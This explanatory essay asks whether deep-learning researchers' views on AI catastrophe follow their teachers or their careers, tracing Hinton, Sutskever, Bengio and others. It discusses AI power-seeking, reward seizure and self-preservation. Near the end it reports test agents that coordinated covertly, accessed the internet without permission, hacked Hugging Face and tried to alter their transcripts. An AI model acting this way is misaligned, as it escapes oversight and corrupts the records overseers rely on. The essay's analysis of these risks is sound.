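# Teachers and students in deep learning and their views on AI risk

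## The teachers, their students and what is being compared

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs that learn from examples, using artificial neural networks made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the connections to improve the network's answers. Today's chatbots and image generators all work this way. Before about 2012 the field was small, and a few professors in Toronto, Montreal and California taught many of the people who later ran research at the big AI companies. Some of these teachers and students now publicly disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Do a researcher's teachers help explain his or her view of that danger, or does the researcher's career explain it better?

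### The people

Geoffrey Hinton spent much of his career at the University of Toronto and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024) describes how he and two graduate students built a network in 2012 that could identify objects in pictures. They then formed a company, which Google bought for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for ten years before he retired in 2023. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and served as its chief scientist. He now works at Safe Superintelligence Inc., according to *Ilya Sutskever*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp.

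Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio, in *Main titles and distinctions*, his online CV, also lists his post as co-president and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. His student Ian Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. Goodfellow has since worked at Google, Apple and Google DeepMind, where, as he told Mila's *Spotlight on our Alumni*, he turned to the control of fusion reactors. (Mila is the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.)

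Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist, co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online-course company Coursera. Michael I. Jordan, his doctoral supervisor, is a statistician and computer scientist who moved from MIT to Berkeley in 1998. Stuart Russell, also at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig.

Fei-Fei Li, at Stanford, led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that the 2012 network became known for classifying. She did her doctorate at Caltech with Pietro Perona, who works on computer vision, and Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness. Her student Andrej Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and then ran the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot. In May 2026 Fortune reported that he had joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to work on pre-training, the large training runs that give a model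 its core abilities.

### Who taught whom

A supervisor here is the person formally responsible for a doctoral thesis. A postdoctoral host is the senior researcher in whose group someone works shortly after the doctorate. The first seven rows of the table list the ties people usually mean when they discuss these pairs, and the rest list links between the families.

| Teacher or colleague | Student or colleague | Kind of tie | Where and when |
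|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Sutskever | Supervisor | Toronto, doctorate 2013 |
| Bengio | Goodfellow | Supervisor, with Aaron Courville as co-supervisor | Montreal, thesis 2014 |
| Jordan | Ng | Supervisor | MIT, then Berkeley, 1997–2003 |
| Russell | Ng | Coauthor | Berkeley, paper of 1999 |
| Perona | Li | Supervisor | Caltech, doctorate 2005 |
| Koch | Li | Co-supervisor | Caltech, doctorate 2005 |
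| Li | Karpathy | Supervisor | Stanford, 2011–2015 |
| Jordan | Bengio | Postdoctoral host | MIT, 1991–1992 |
| Ng | Goodfellow | Course teacher, head of an undergraduate research project | Stanford, before Montreal |
| Ng | Sutskever | Postdoctoral host | Stanford, about two months in late 2012 |
| Hinton | Karpathy | Course teacher | Toronto, between 2005 and 2009 |
| Ng | Karpathy | Host of a first-year rotation, later coauthor | Stanford, from 2011 |
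| Hinton | Jordan | Coauthor | Paper of 1991 |

Russell was Ng's coauthor but never his supervisor. Jordan's CV, *Vitae*, lists Ng among his graduate students from 1997 to 2003. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studies when one can change the rewards given to a learning program without changing which behaviour is best for it. Russell did supervise others at Berkeley in that period. Parr's thesis, *Hierarchical Control and Learning for Markov Decision Processes*, names him as chair of the thesis committee. The roles are easy to mix up because Russell and Jordan also wrote together. They and Eric Xing, one of Jordan's students, were runners-up for a best student paper award in 2003.

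The link between Jordan and Bengio is the best documented of the cross-links, because both men record it. Jordan lists Bengio as a postdoc for 1991–92, and Bengio says he spent that year in Jordan's group at MIT, before a second postdoctoral year at Bell Laboratories with Larry Jackel and LeCun. Ng was also in Jordan's group, for about six years.

Goodfellow studied with Ng at Stanford before he came to Montreal. He told Mila that he changed his major to computer science, started taking all of Ng's classes and worked on Ng's robotics project. In the acknowledgments to his thesis, *Deep learning of representations and its application to computer vision*, Goodfellow (2014) thanks Ng among several people at Stanford who got him interested in machine learning. He also briefly thanks Sutskever for help during an internship at Google.

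Sutskever also worked with Ng, though only briefly before returning to Toronto. On his old Toronto home page, *Ilya Sutskever*, he says he studied under Hinton, was a postdoc in Ng's group, co-founded DNNresearch (which Google bought) and then joined Google Brain.

Karpathy has the most complicated record. He writes in *Andrej Karpathy* that he first got into deep learning as a Toronto undergraduate, in Hinton's class and reading groups. The dates are consistent with this, since Hinton's University of Toronto CV lists him as a professor there from October 2001 and Karpathy's degree ran from 2005 to 2009. In *andrej karpathy interview*, a recording from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, he recalls how Hinton talked about the "mind of the network" and how something about it felt magical. He then went to Stanford, where Li was his adviser and he did a first-year rotation that included Ng.

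There are also smaller connections. Wikipedia's *Michael I. Jordan* cites a 1991 paper by Jordan, Hinton and two others. Its first author, Robert Jacobs, was Jordan's postdoc at the time. Percy Liang, who did his doctorate with Jordan, published with Karpathy in 2017. Ng listed Olga Russakovsky among his doctoral students on an older Stanford page, and she is the first author of a 2015 paper with Karpathy and Li.

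These ties form a network, with Ng near the middle, and dividing it into four family trees would leave some ties out. Karpathy, for example, learned from Hinton, Ng and Li. If each of the three answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, Karpathy would have a seven in eight chance of agreeing with at least one of them, even if none had influenced him. A fair test therefore has to settle in advance which ties count. Doctoral supervision is the obvious choice because it lasts for years and leaves a public record, while two months in someone's group is a weaker tie.

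Counting only formal supervisors would miss Hinton, though, who never supervised Bengio but may have been his most important teacher. Bengio told ACM ByteCast (2024), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, that his own doctoral supervisor "was not really into these things" and that nobody else at his university was either. He found people who shared his interests at conferences, where he met LeCun and eventually Hinton. He credits Hinton with the idea of distributed representation, in which a pattern of activity across many units stands for a concept, and says it inspired a lot of his later work.

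### The parts of a risk view

People who argue about "AI risk" are often arguing about different things, so some definitions first.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled meaning. Bengio told ACM ByteCast that it means human-level intelligence, a machine as competent as a person at any or most cognitive tasks. "Any" is a much higher bar than "most", so two people who give different dates for AGI may just be using different definitions. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Bengio sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and notes that specialised systems already beat people at Go and at predicting protein structures.

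Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If alignment fails in a capable enough system, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Mass unemployment would be terrible but would not normally count as one.

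A person's risk view then has four parts:

- how likely an AI catastrophe is;
- how soon it could come;
- what governments and companies should do about it;
- whether to keep building more capable systems in the meantime.

People can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about what to do. Suppose Maria and Tom work at the same frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general models, and both put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10%. Maria resigns because she thinks every strong competitor makes the others hurry, so her work raises that chance. Tom stays because he thinks rivals will build the same systems whatever he does, and that careful people inside the lab might lower the chance to 9%. They disagree about what happens if one person or one company stops, and a survey of probability estimates alone would not show that disagreement.

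People who disagree about the risk can also work at the same lab. Tom, for example, may share an office with someone who thinks the risk is zero. A job at a frontier lab is therefore poor evidence of how high a person thinks the risk is.

### What each explanation predicts

Academic lineage is the chain of research training from a supervisor to their students and then to those students' own students. If lineage shapes views on AI risk, supervisors and their students should agree more often than unrelated researchers do, and students of the same supervisor should hold similar views.

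Teachers and students must be compared with unrelated researchers, who also agree quite often. If 70% of the field would answer yes to a question, two researchers drawn at random would give the same answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). The table has six pairs of main figures in which one supervised or co-supervised the other, so chance alone would produce about three or four agreements. Resemblance among students of one teacher is even harder to check here, because no two of these eleven people had the same doctoral supervisor. A proper test would need longer lists, such as the 80 or so graduate students Jordan names.

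If careers explain views on AI risk, people with similar employers and roles should hold similar views, whoever their teachers were, and a person's views should shift after a change of job. Hinton, for example, left Google, Sutskever left OpenAI, and Karpathy has gone from OpenAI to Tesla, back to OpenAI, then to teaching on his own and now to Anthropic.

The career explanation can mislead in two ways. First, it can be circular. The fourth part of a risk view, whether to keep building, nearly describes the person's job, so a person's employer will naturally predict it. The explanation is supported only if employer also predicts the other parts, especially likelihood. Second, outsiders see people's statements, not their beliefs. Confino writes that Hinton retired from Google to free himself of corporate constraints that might have limited his warnings. When someone speaks differently after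 leaving a company, the change may be in what they feel able to say.

The two explanations also partly overlap, because teachers help shape their students' careers. Sutskever, for example, reached Google through the company he started with Hinton. Comparing only people with similar jobs to isolate the teacher's effect would therefore leave out any part of that effect that came through the job.

### Influence and selection

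If teachers and their students agree more often than they would by chance, influence or selection could explain it. Influence means that a teacher changes what a student believes, or the reverse. Selection means that people who already think alike choose each other.

Students in this group chose their teachers. Goodfellow told Mila that a friend had introduced him to deep learning, that he was already taken with it when he applied for doctorates, and that he really wanted to join Hinton's or Bengio's lab. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a short University of Toronto alumni profile, Sutskever writes that he chose Toronto for graduate school because he was interested in neural networks.

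Students chose supervisors by research topic, not by their views about catastrophe, which few students would have asked about at the time. I don't think that removes the problem, as Goodfellow's thesis best illustrates. Its summary opens by describing the work as a few small steps towards solving general artificial intelligence. Someone who joins a neural network lab because he expects such networks to lead to general intelligence already has an opinion about what is possible, and perhaps about when. If his supervisor shares that opinion, he may not have learned it from the supervisor.

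Careers present the same difficulty. A company can change its employees' opinions, but people can also choose an employer that suits the opinions they already hold. Goodfellow, for example, told Mila that he had long been increasingly worried about climate change, and that he joined DeepMind shortly after learning of its paper on controlling fusion reactors. His concern came before the job, but someone who knew only his job and his opinions might conclude that fusion work had made him care about the climate. He also says that cyberpunk fiction and the computer game *Deus Ex* made him worry about the misuse of AI as a teenager, before he studied under Ng or Bengio or worked for any of his employers.

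The order of events helps to separate influence from selection. A view that someone stated before the training or job cannot have come from it. But a person may start to change their mind, move jobs because of that and state the new view only later, so the order of statements isn't conclusive. Students who were assigned a teacher would provide better evidence, because they had no chance to select one, but doctoral students in deep learning generally choose their teachers.

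A teacher and student can also change their minds together because they saw the same thing. Bengio told ACM ByteCast that ChatGPT surprised both him and Hinton, even though Hinton worked at Google, where colleagues were developing very similar models. Bengio had expected machines to need at least another ten years, perhaps several decades, to master language. If two people revise their views in the same few months after the same surprise, their agreement may have nothing to do with who taught whom or who paid them.

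## The public record of Hinton and Sutskever

Hinton says he became alarmed about AI in the first months of 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Sutskever, his former student, had described much the same danger in a documentary four years earlier, so it is hard to argue that Hinton passed his alarm on to Sutskever. The dates don't show whether Sutskever influenced Hinton, or whether the two hold the same view.

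### Hinton up to his departure from Google

Hinton had worried about intelligent machines before 2023, but he thought they were a long way off. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a November 2015 New Yorker article, Raffi Khatchadourian reported that Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. Hinton also told him that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". So he already doubted in 2015 that people could control such a machine, and in 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of when it would arrive.

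Hinton explained the change in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), a machine-made transcript of a conversation with a journalist. He had been trying to work out how analog hardware could run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. Analog hardware uses far less power than digital hardware, but no two pieces behave exactly alike, so what one has learned is of little use to another. Brains have the same drawback. Digital hardware can run exact copies of the same model.

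Hinton told Thompson that copies of a model can share trillions of bits. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a model and gives each one a different shelf of a library. Each copy works out how its connections should change to predict its own shelf better (engineers call this a gradient). The training program averages the thousand gradients and makes the same change to every copy, so each copy learns from the whole library after reading only one shelf. A thousand people who split up a library would have to spend years talking to each other to do the same, because people share knowledge a sentence at a time. Hinton concluded that digital intelligence was a better form of intelligence and would overtake people sooner than he had thought.

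Engineers at Google and elsewhere had pooled gradients in this way for about ten years, so the mechanism alone doesn't explain why Hinton changed his mind in 2023. The models' performance was new. In interviews that spring he often brought up PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny. He told Thompson that he and LeCun differ mainly over whether the models are already intelligent. Hinton thinks they are, while LeCun thinks a cat is more intelligent. By 2026 Hinton was going further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports his argument that a model can learn from its own contradictions. If it reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that conflicts with another belief, it has found a mistake to correct without needing new data.

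Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. He admitted to Thompson that in 2016 he had expected AI to read medical images much better than clinicians by 2021. He said it would take another five to ten years. He also underestimated how well AI would handle language.

Hinton argues that a clever machine could become dangerous through the subgoals it sets. An AI agent that has to get someone from Europe to North America, for example, needs the subgoal of getting them to the airport. Once a system can set its own subgoals, getting more control is one that helps with almost everything. Thompson objected that the quickest way to get him to the airport might be to tie him up and throw him in a car. Hinton doubted that a system would do this, because one that clever should know better than to act obviously against people's interests. He fears a system that runs everything competently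 on our behalf and then becomes slightly more interested in itself than in us. He has since used stronger language. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that an AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even with no bad actor involved.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied, in a post that Lichtenberg quotes, that language model researchers are creating interactive fiction, not beings. This is a fair reply to Hinton's claim to Thompson that chatbots already have subjective experience. It is a weaker reply to the argument about subgoals, because a program can pursue a subgoal without having experiences, as a chess program does when it takes a queen.

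Hinton's warnings began shortly before he left Google. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* transcribes part of an interview that CBS broadcast in March 2023. Asked for the chances of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed, said they were somewhere between nought and 100 percent, and then said it was "not inconceivable". He told Thompson that around that time he was also talking to other people who were scared, and they encouraged him to go public. He names only one of them, who appears in the transcript as Roger Gross and is probably Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at Toronto. Hinton announced his departure at the start of May. Wanting to speak freely was only one of his reasons, and he told Thompson that at 75 he had decided to retire anyway.

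### Hinton's two probabilities

Hinton's best-known figure is a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. He gave it in December 2024, and Lichtenberg still attributed it to him in June 2026. But he also said in 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%, as quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone.

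The website argues for a position, but Hinton did give the higher figure, and he explained in the same answer why he doesn't normally use it. Other people think the risk is lower, and he gets to 10 to 20% by taking into account "the opinions of everybody I know". The higher figure is his own judgement before he allows for his colleagues' opinions.

Hinton didn't say how he combines the opinions, but a simple average shows how much they can change his estimate. If he says 50% and four colleagues each say 5%, the average is 14%.

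This is legitimate, because if sensible people have seen the same evidence and disagree with you, you may well be wrong. But it makes Hinton's public figure hard to use for comparing teachers with students. "Everybody I know" presumably includes some of his former students. If so, their opinions are already part of his number, and he and they would agree to some extent simply because of how he calculated it.

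None of these figures is precise. TechSpot quotes Hinton as calling his 10 to 20% estimate "just a wild guess", and in that instance he meant the chance of AI taking over, which would not necessarily kill everyone. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, a machine-generated summary of another talk, gives his estimate as a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years.

In the autumn of 2026 Hinton endorsed an estimate covering a shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton then told the BBC that 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports. In November Amar Ujala (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported that in an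 American television interview he had also supported the estimate of more than 10% within a decade. His earlier estimate of 10 to 20% over 30 years, if the risk is spread evenly, is about 3.5 to 7% in the first ten, so the newer figure is higher. However, Hinton was endorsing other people's estimate and not offering one of his own.

### Hinton in 2026

At a company summit in New York in late May, Hinton said that companies are racing to make the smartest possible AI, and that he expects this competition to produce beings that aren't nice to people. He compared this to human evolution, saying that fighting between bands of apes had made people loyal to their own group and nasty to others. He thinks that developers could still make AI that cares about people, but that hardly anyone is trying.

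On 16 September Hinton spoke to members of Congress at a closed briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. The Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026) says that almost everyone who came was a Democrat and that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) places this answer inside the briefing, while SBS places it afterwards. He meant the time left to set up safeguards, though some headlines made it sound as if he were predicting superintelligence within a year. His reason for urgency was that AI has begun to design better AI, and he told reporters, "We need to slow down."

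He also called that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, a "little Chernobyl". OpenAI's AI agents had hacked the platform during a test. By November he was using a milder comparison, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, according to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, a Romanian report on his interview with the Guardian. He expects the real Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps an attack that causes a massive power failure or paralyses the financial system for a week. He also said in the interview that he isn't a pessimist and that AI could bring a wonderful future, but that we might have been better off never developing it.

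Hinton's timelines have also shortened. Amar Ujala reports that he now expects AI to be smarter than people in three to ten years. Until recently he had put the danger about a decade away, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian report on a meeting of European leaders in Dublin. He began to consider much earlier dates after reading the forecasts of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sees a high risk of loss of control within three years. Neither Christiano nor Grosse was Hinton's student or teacher. When Hinton names people who affected his view of the risk, he tends to name colleagues.

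In October he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

### Sutskever at OpenAI

Sutskever left Google in 2015 to co-found OpenAI. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* credits him with the idea that models would improve enormously if developers kept adding parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), data and computing power. OpenAI's GPT models came out of that idea. He was already talking about the dangers of very advanced AI in 2019, while OpenAI was still scaling up, though Xataka describes him as gradually giving up on scale and turning to those dangers. In the documentary *iHuman*, he compared how such an AI might treat people to how people treat animals. We don't hate animals, he said, but when we want to build a highway between two cities, we don't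 ask their permission.

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike announced OpenAI's Superalignment team, which they would co-lead. They wrote in the announcement, which *If Anyone Builds It* quotes, that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, that it might arrive this decade and that nobody knew how to control it. Companies mostly aligned their models by having people rate answers and training the models to produce highly rated ones. This stops working once people can no longer judge the answers. The team gave itself four years to solve the problem. It wanted to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then run many copies of it to do most of the remaining work.

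OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people who knew the team, that it never got close to that amount.

The team published one notable experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), which Sutskever co-wrote. They couldn't yet test whether people can supervise a superintelligence, so they tested whether a weak model can supervise a strong one. A GPT-2-level model labelled the training examples, making some mistakes, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. With the best method, GPT-4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, which was much better than its supervisor but clearly worse than it would have done with correct labels. This is mildly encouraging, though a superintelligence with its own goals might have a reason to deceive its supervisors, which GPT-4 did not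 have.

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and three other board members removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Three days later, with nearly all the staff threatening to leave, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part. He signed the staff's letter asking for Altman's return, and Altman was back within the week.

In October 2025, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo before the vote. It opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. People often describe the vote instead as a fight over safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, for example, writes that Sutskever wanted to prevent development so rapid that it would endanger the public, while Altman wanted a profit-making company. The two reasons can go together, since a board that can't trust the chief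 executive can't oversee safety either. But the memo makes the vote weaker evidence of Sutskever's view of AI risk than most retellings suggest.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to iFeng's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), the company has one goal, one product and one roadmap, and it treats safety and capability as a single technical problem, an approach it calls "scale in peace". The founders initially said they would release nothing until they had a safe superintelligence.

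Sutskever softened this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because superintelligence might take a long time and people find it hard to imagine a very powerful AI until they see one. He expected governments and companies to become much more careful once they saw one. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then surpasses people, was 5 to 20 years away. He argued that today's models won't get there just by being made larger, because they generalise far worse than people do. According to iFeng's summary, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was now returning to an age of research.

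Sutskever also said he would want a superintelligence to care about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier to build than an AI that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so humans would be a tiny part of what such a system cared about. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best criterion. He added that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest systems, but he didn't know how. He was open about these gaps, which are large for someone whose company exists to solve this problem.

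Very little is known about SSI's work. In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in the company, and Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that the deal should increase SSI's capacity to train models tenfold. Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling up. Globes puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion, and reports that SSI has just over 50 employees. In early August Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that it planned to release its first model that month. It is unclear whether it has done so.

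The rumours are about a model that keeps learning after release by updating its own connections as it reads. Globes cites experts who think this could also make the model safer, but it could just as well make it less safe. Developers test a model before release, and the more it changes afterwards, the less those tests apply to the system people are using.

### Where they agree and disagree

| Part of the risk view | Hinton | Sutskever |
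|---|---|---|
| How likely | Over 50% on his own judgement, 10 to 20% after allowing for others | Extinction is possible (2023); he gave no number |
| How soon | Smarter than people in 3 to 10 years (November 2026) | Learns like a person, then surpasses people, in 5 to 20 years (November 2025) |
| What to do | Strong regulation and a slower race | Gradual release and cooperation between companies on safety |
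| Keep building? | Slow down, and work on AI that cares about people | Yes, in a company devoted to safe superintelligence |

Hinton and Sutskever both take the risk of losing control of AI seriously, and both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Sutskever hasn't said how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, and his decision to build superintelligence doesn't show it either, so nobody can say whether the two agree on the probability.

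Their timelines have moved in opposite directions. In May 2023 Hinton tweeted that he expected 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Sutskever gave the same range two and a half years later, but by then Hinton's estimates were getting shorter. They also disagree about the technology. Sutskever thinks progress needs new ideas, while Hinton said in 2026 that language models can get hugely smarter without a lot more data.

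Hinton and Sutskever disagree most about whether a careful company can build superintelligence safely. Hinton thinks commercial competition will produce AI that isn't nice to people. According to 24 Chasa, he told Channel 4 News that he also doesn't accept staying ahead of China as a reason to carry on. Sutskever tried to avoid the race by founding SSI, which has no products to sell. But SSI has taken billions from investors who will want a return, and Globes reports that some of them are thought to be pressing for a launch. If so, SSI is also under the commercial pressure that worries Hinton.

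Hinton and Sutskever hope for similar solutions to AI risk. In October 2023, Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that he wanted machines to look on people as parents look on their children. Nearly two years later, in August 2025, Hinton said companies should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it would want to protect people. Hinton may have got the image from his former student, although parents are an obvious example of more capable people looking after less capable ones.

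### What they say about each other

In October 2024, at a press conference about his Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was particularly proud that one of his students had fired Sam Altman. He explained that Altman had turned out to be much less concerned with safety than with profits. Sutskever, the student, had said he deeply regretted the firing. Hinton's reason for approving of it also differs from the main one in Sutskever's memo.

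Hinton had made a similar point to Thompson that May, two weeks after Sutskever left OpenAI. He said the company had run an experiment that pitted safety against profits, and profits had clearly won. He expected OpenAI's new safety group to take the danger to humanity much less seriously than Sutskever's team had.

Sutskever has said less about Hinton, at least about Hinton's warnings. When the University of Toronto gave him an honorary degree in June 2025, he said he was lucky to have had Hinton as a teacher there. He also told the graduates that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should eventually be able to do everything the brain does. Hinton believes the same. He answered "No" when Thompson asked him whether there was anything in the human mind that a machine couldn't replicate.

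In Toronto, Sutskever is more likely to have acquired the belief that a machine could do anything a mind can than a view about AI catastrophe. That belief makes superintelligence easier to take seriously. But Sutskever approached Hinton because he was already interested in learning machines, so he may have held the belief before they met.

The clearest evidence of influence is of Sutskever, the student, influencing Hinton's views on scale. In a 2024 conversation with Joel Hellermark, the founder of the software company Sana, Hinton recalled that Sutskever always used to say you only had to make a network bigger and it would work better. Hinton had thought this was a bit of a cop-out and that they would need new ideas too, but he now thinks Sutskever was basically right. The success of very large models is a good part of why Hinton stopped believing that superintelligence was decades away.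 Sutskever therefore helped to change his mind, mostly by building the systems that alarmed him.

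## The public record of Bengio and Goodfellow

Bengio began to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously in 2023, about ten years after David Krueger, a student who was already worried about it, arrived in his lab. Krueger is now a machine learning professor in Montreal. Goodfellow, Bengio's better-known student, has said little in public about catastrophe, but he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

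### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

For most of his career, Bengio thought about how intelligence works and not about what people might do with his results. He calls this short-sighted in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He later became interested in AI's effects on society as companies adopted deep learning. He worked on the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, and wanted regulations against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

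In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of a capable machine if they give it the wrong objective. Bengio writes that he understood the argument intellectually but hadn't digested what it meant for his own career. He still believed that AI research was on a good path.

His reasons were common in the field. Human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away, and people would enjoy the benefits of weaker systems long before then. Nobody knew what such an AI would look like, so it seemed too early to design safety measures for it. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, an imaginary sceptic asks whether anyone could have written airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers, and Bengio answers, "I used to think exactly like this".

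When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its mistakes. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had argued in his papers that neural networks lacked some ingredients for such reasoning, yet GPT-4 had probably improved mainly through more computing power and data.

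He also had a private reason for concern: for over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If existing methods had come this far and his project could supply some of what was missing, human-level AI might be quite close. He shortened his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He gave the new range 95% confidence in the FAQ and 90% in the August essay, so the exact confidence level shouldn't be taken too seriously.

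In an interview that autumn, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, Bengio said he then realized there might be only five years to make AI safe, which Russell's book had shown him was hard. Like Hinton, he mainly changed his view in 2023 of how soon the danger could come. He signed the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In July he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophe at around 20%.

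### What Bengio says about defending one's own work

TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* describes his reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral" and says he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared it to learning that you have been building a bomb when you thought you had been acting well all your life. The BBC ran a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that. He had told the BBC that the subject is emotionally hard for people who have built their career and identity on the idea that their work does good.

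Bengio thinks he ignored the risk for so long partly because of what psychologists call "motivated cognition". In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he explains that people don't let themselves have thoughts that threaten who they think they are. He says he did this himself until he began to wonder whether his children would have a future. He sees the same thing at the AI companies. He says many of their leaders share his concerns but believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition encourages them to see their own work as beneficial.

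Bengio's explanation is based on careers, and he knows many of the people involved. But he wrote it from memory after he had changed his mind, and it doesn't explain the timing. He was a professor in Montreal both in 2019, when Russell's book didn't change his course, and in 2023, when ChatGPT did. It also doesn't show who is right about the risk, because someone who founds a non-profit to pursue one technical idea would also find it painful to conclude that the idea can't work. Bengio accepts that biases probably still affect his own thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

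### From rewards to loss of control

Bengio's main argument starts with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. He used animals as an example to explain the danger on the ACM ByteCast podcast.

Suppose you scold your cat whenever you catch it on the kitchen table. You want it to stay off the table, but it will probably learn to stay off only while you are around, which hardly matters with a cat.

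Suppose you have a grizzly bear in a cage, and you give it fish when it behaves well. The bear wants the fish and doesn't care about your approval. While the cage holds, the bear can get fish only by doing what you want. If it finds a way to open the cage, it can take the fish out of your hands. It then has a reason to stop you from putting it back, because in the cage it would have to earn its fish again.

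The fish stands for an AI system's reward, and the cage stands for the safety measures around the system. A system that took control of its own reward would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. If it were smarter than us, it might hack other computers and copy itself onto them, or talk people into helping it. Like the subgoals Hinton describes, self-preservation would come from the system's other goals without anyone programming it in. If the system succeeded, people would lose control of it. Bengio told Obsolete that he prefers the term "loss of control" to "existential risk", since an AI might take control without destroying us.

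The step from fish to reward is the easiest to attack. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that rewards shape a system's habits but don't necessarily make it pursue reward. This weakens the case that an AI would seize its own reward signal. But Bengio's conclusion could still follow if the system learned some other goal that people hadn't intended, because a shutdown would interrupt that too.

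The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looks like a small version of the bear reaching for the fish. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to complete cyber tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. METR, a research organisation that helped to investigate, judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI could still shut the agents down, but Bengio fears that people won't be able to do that with a smarter system.

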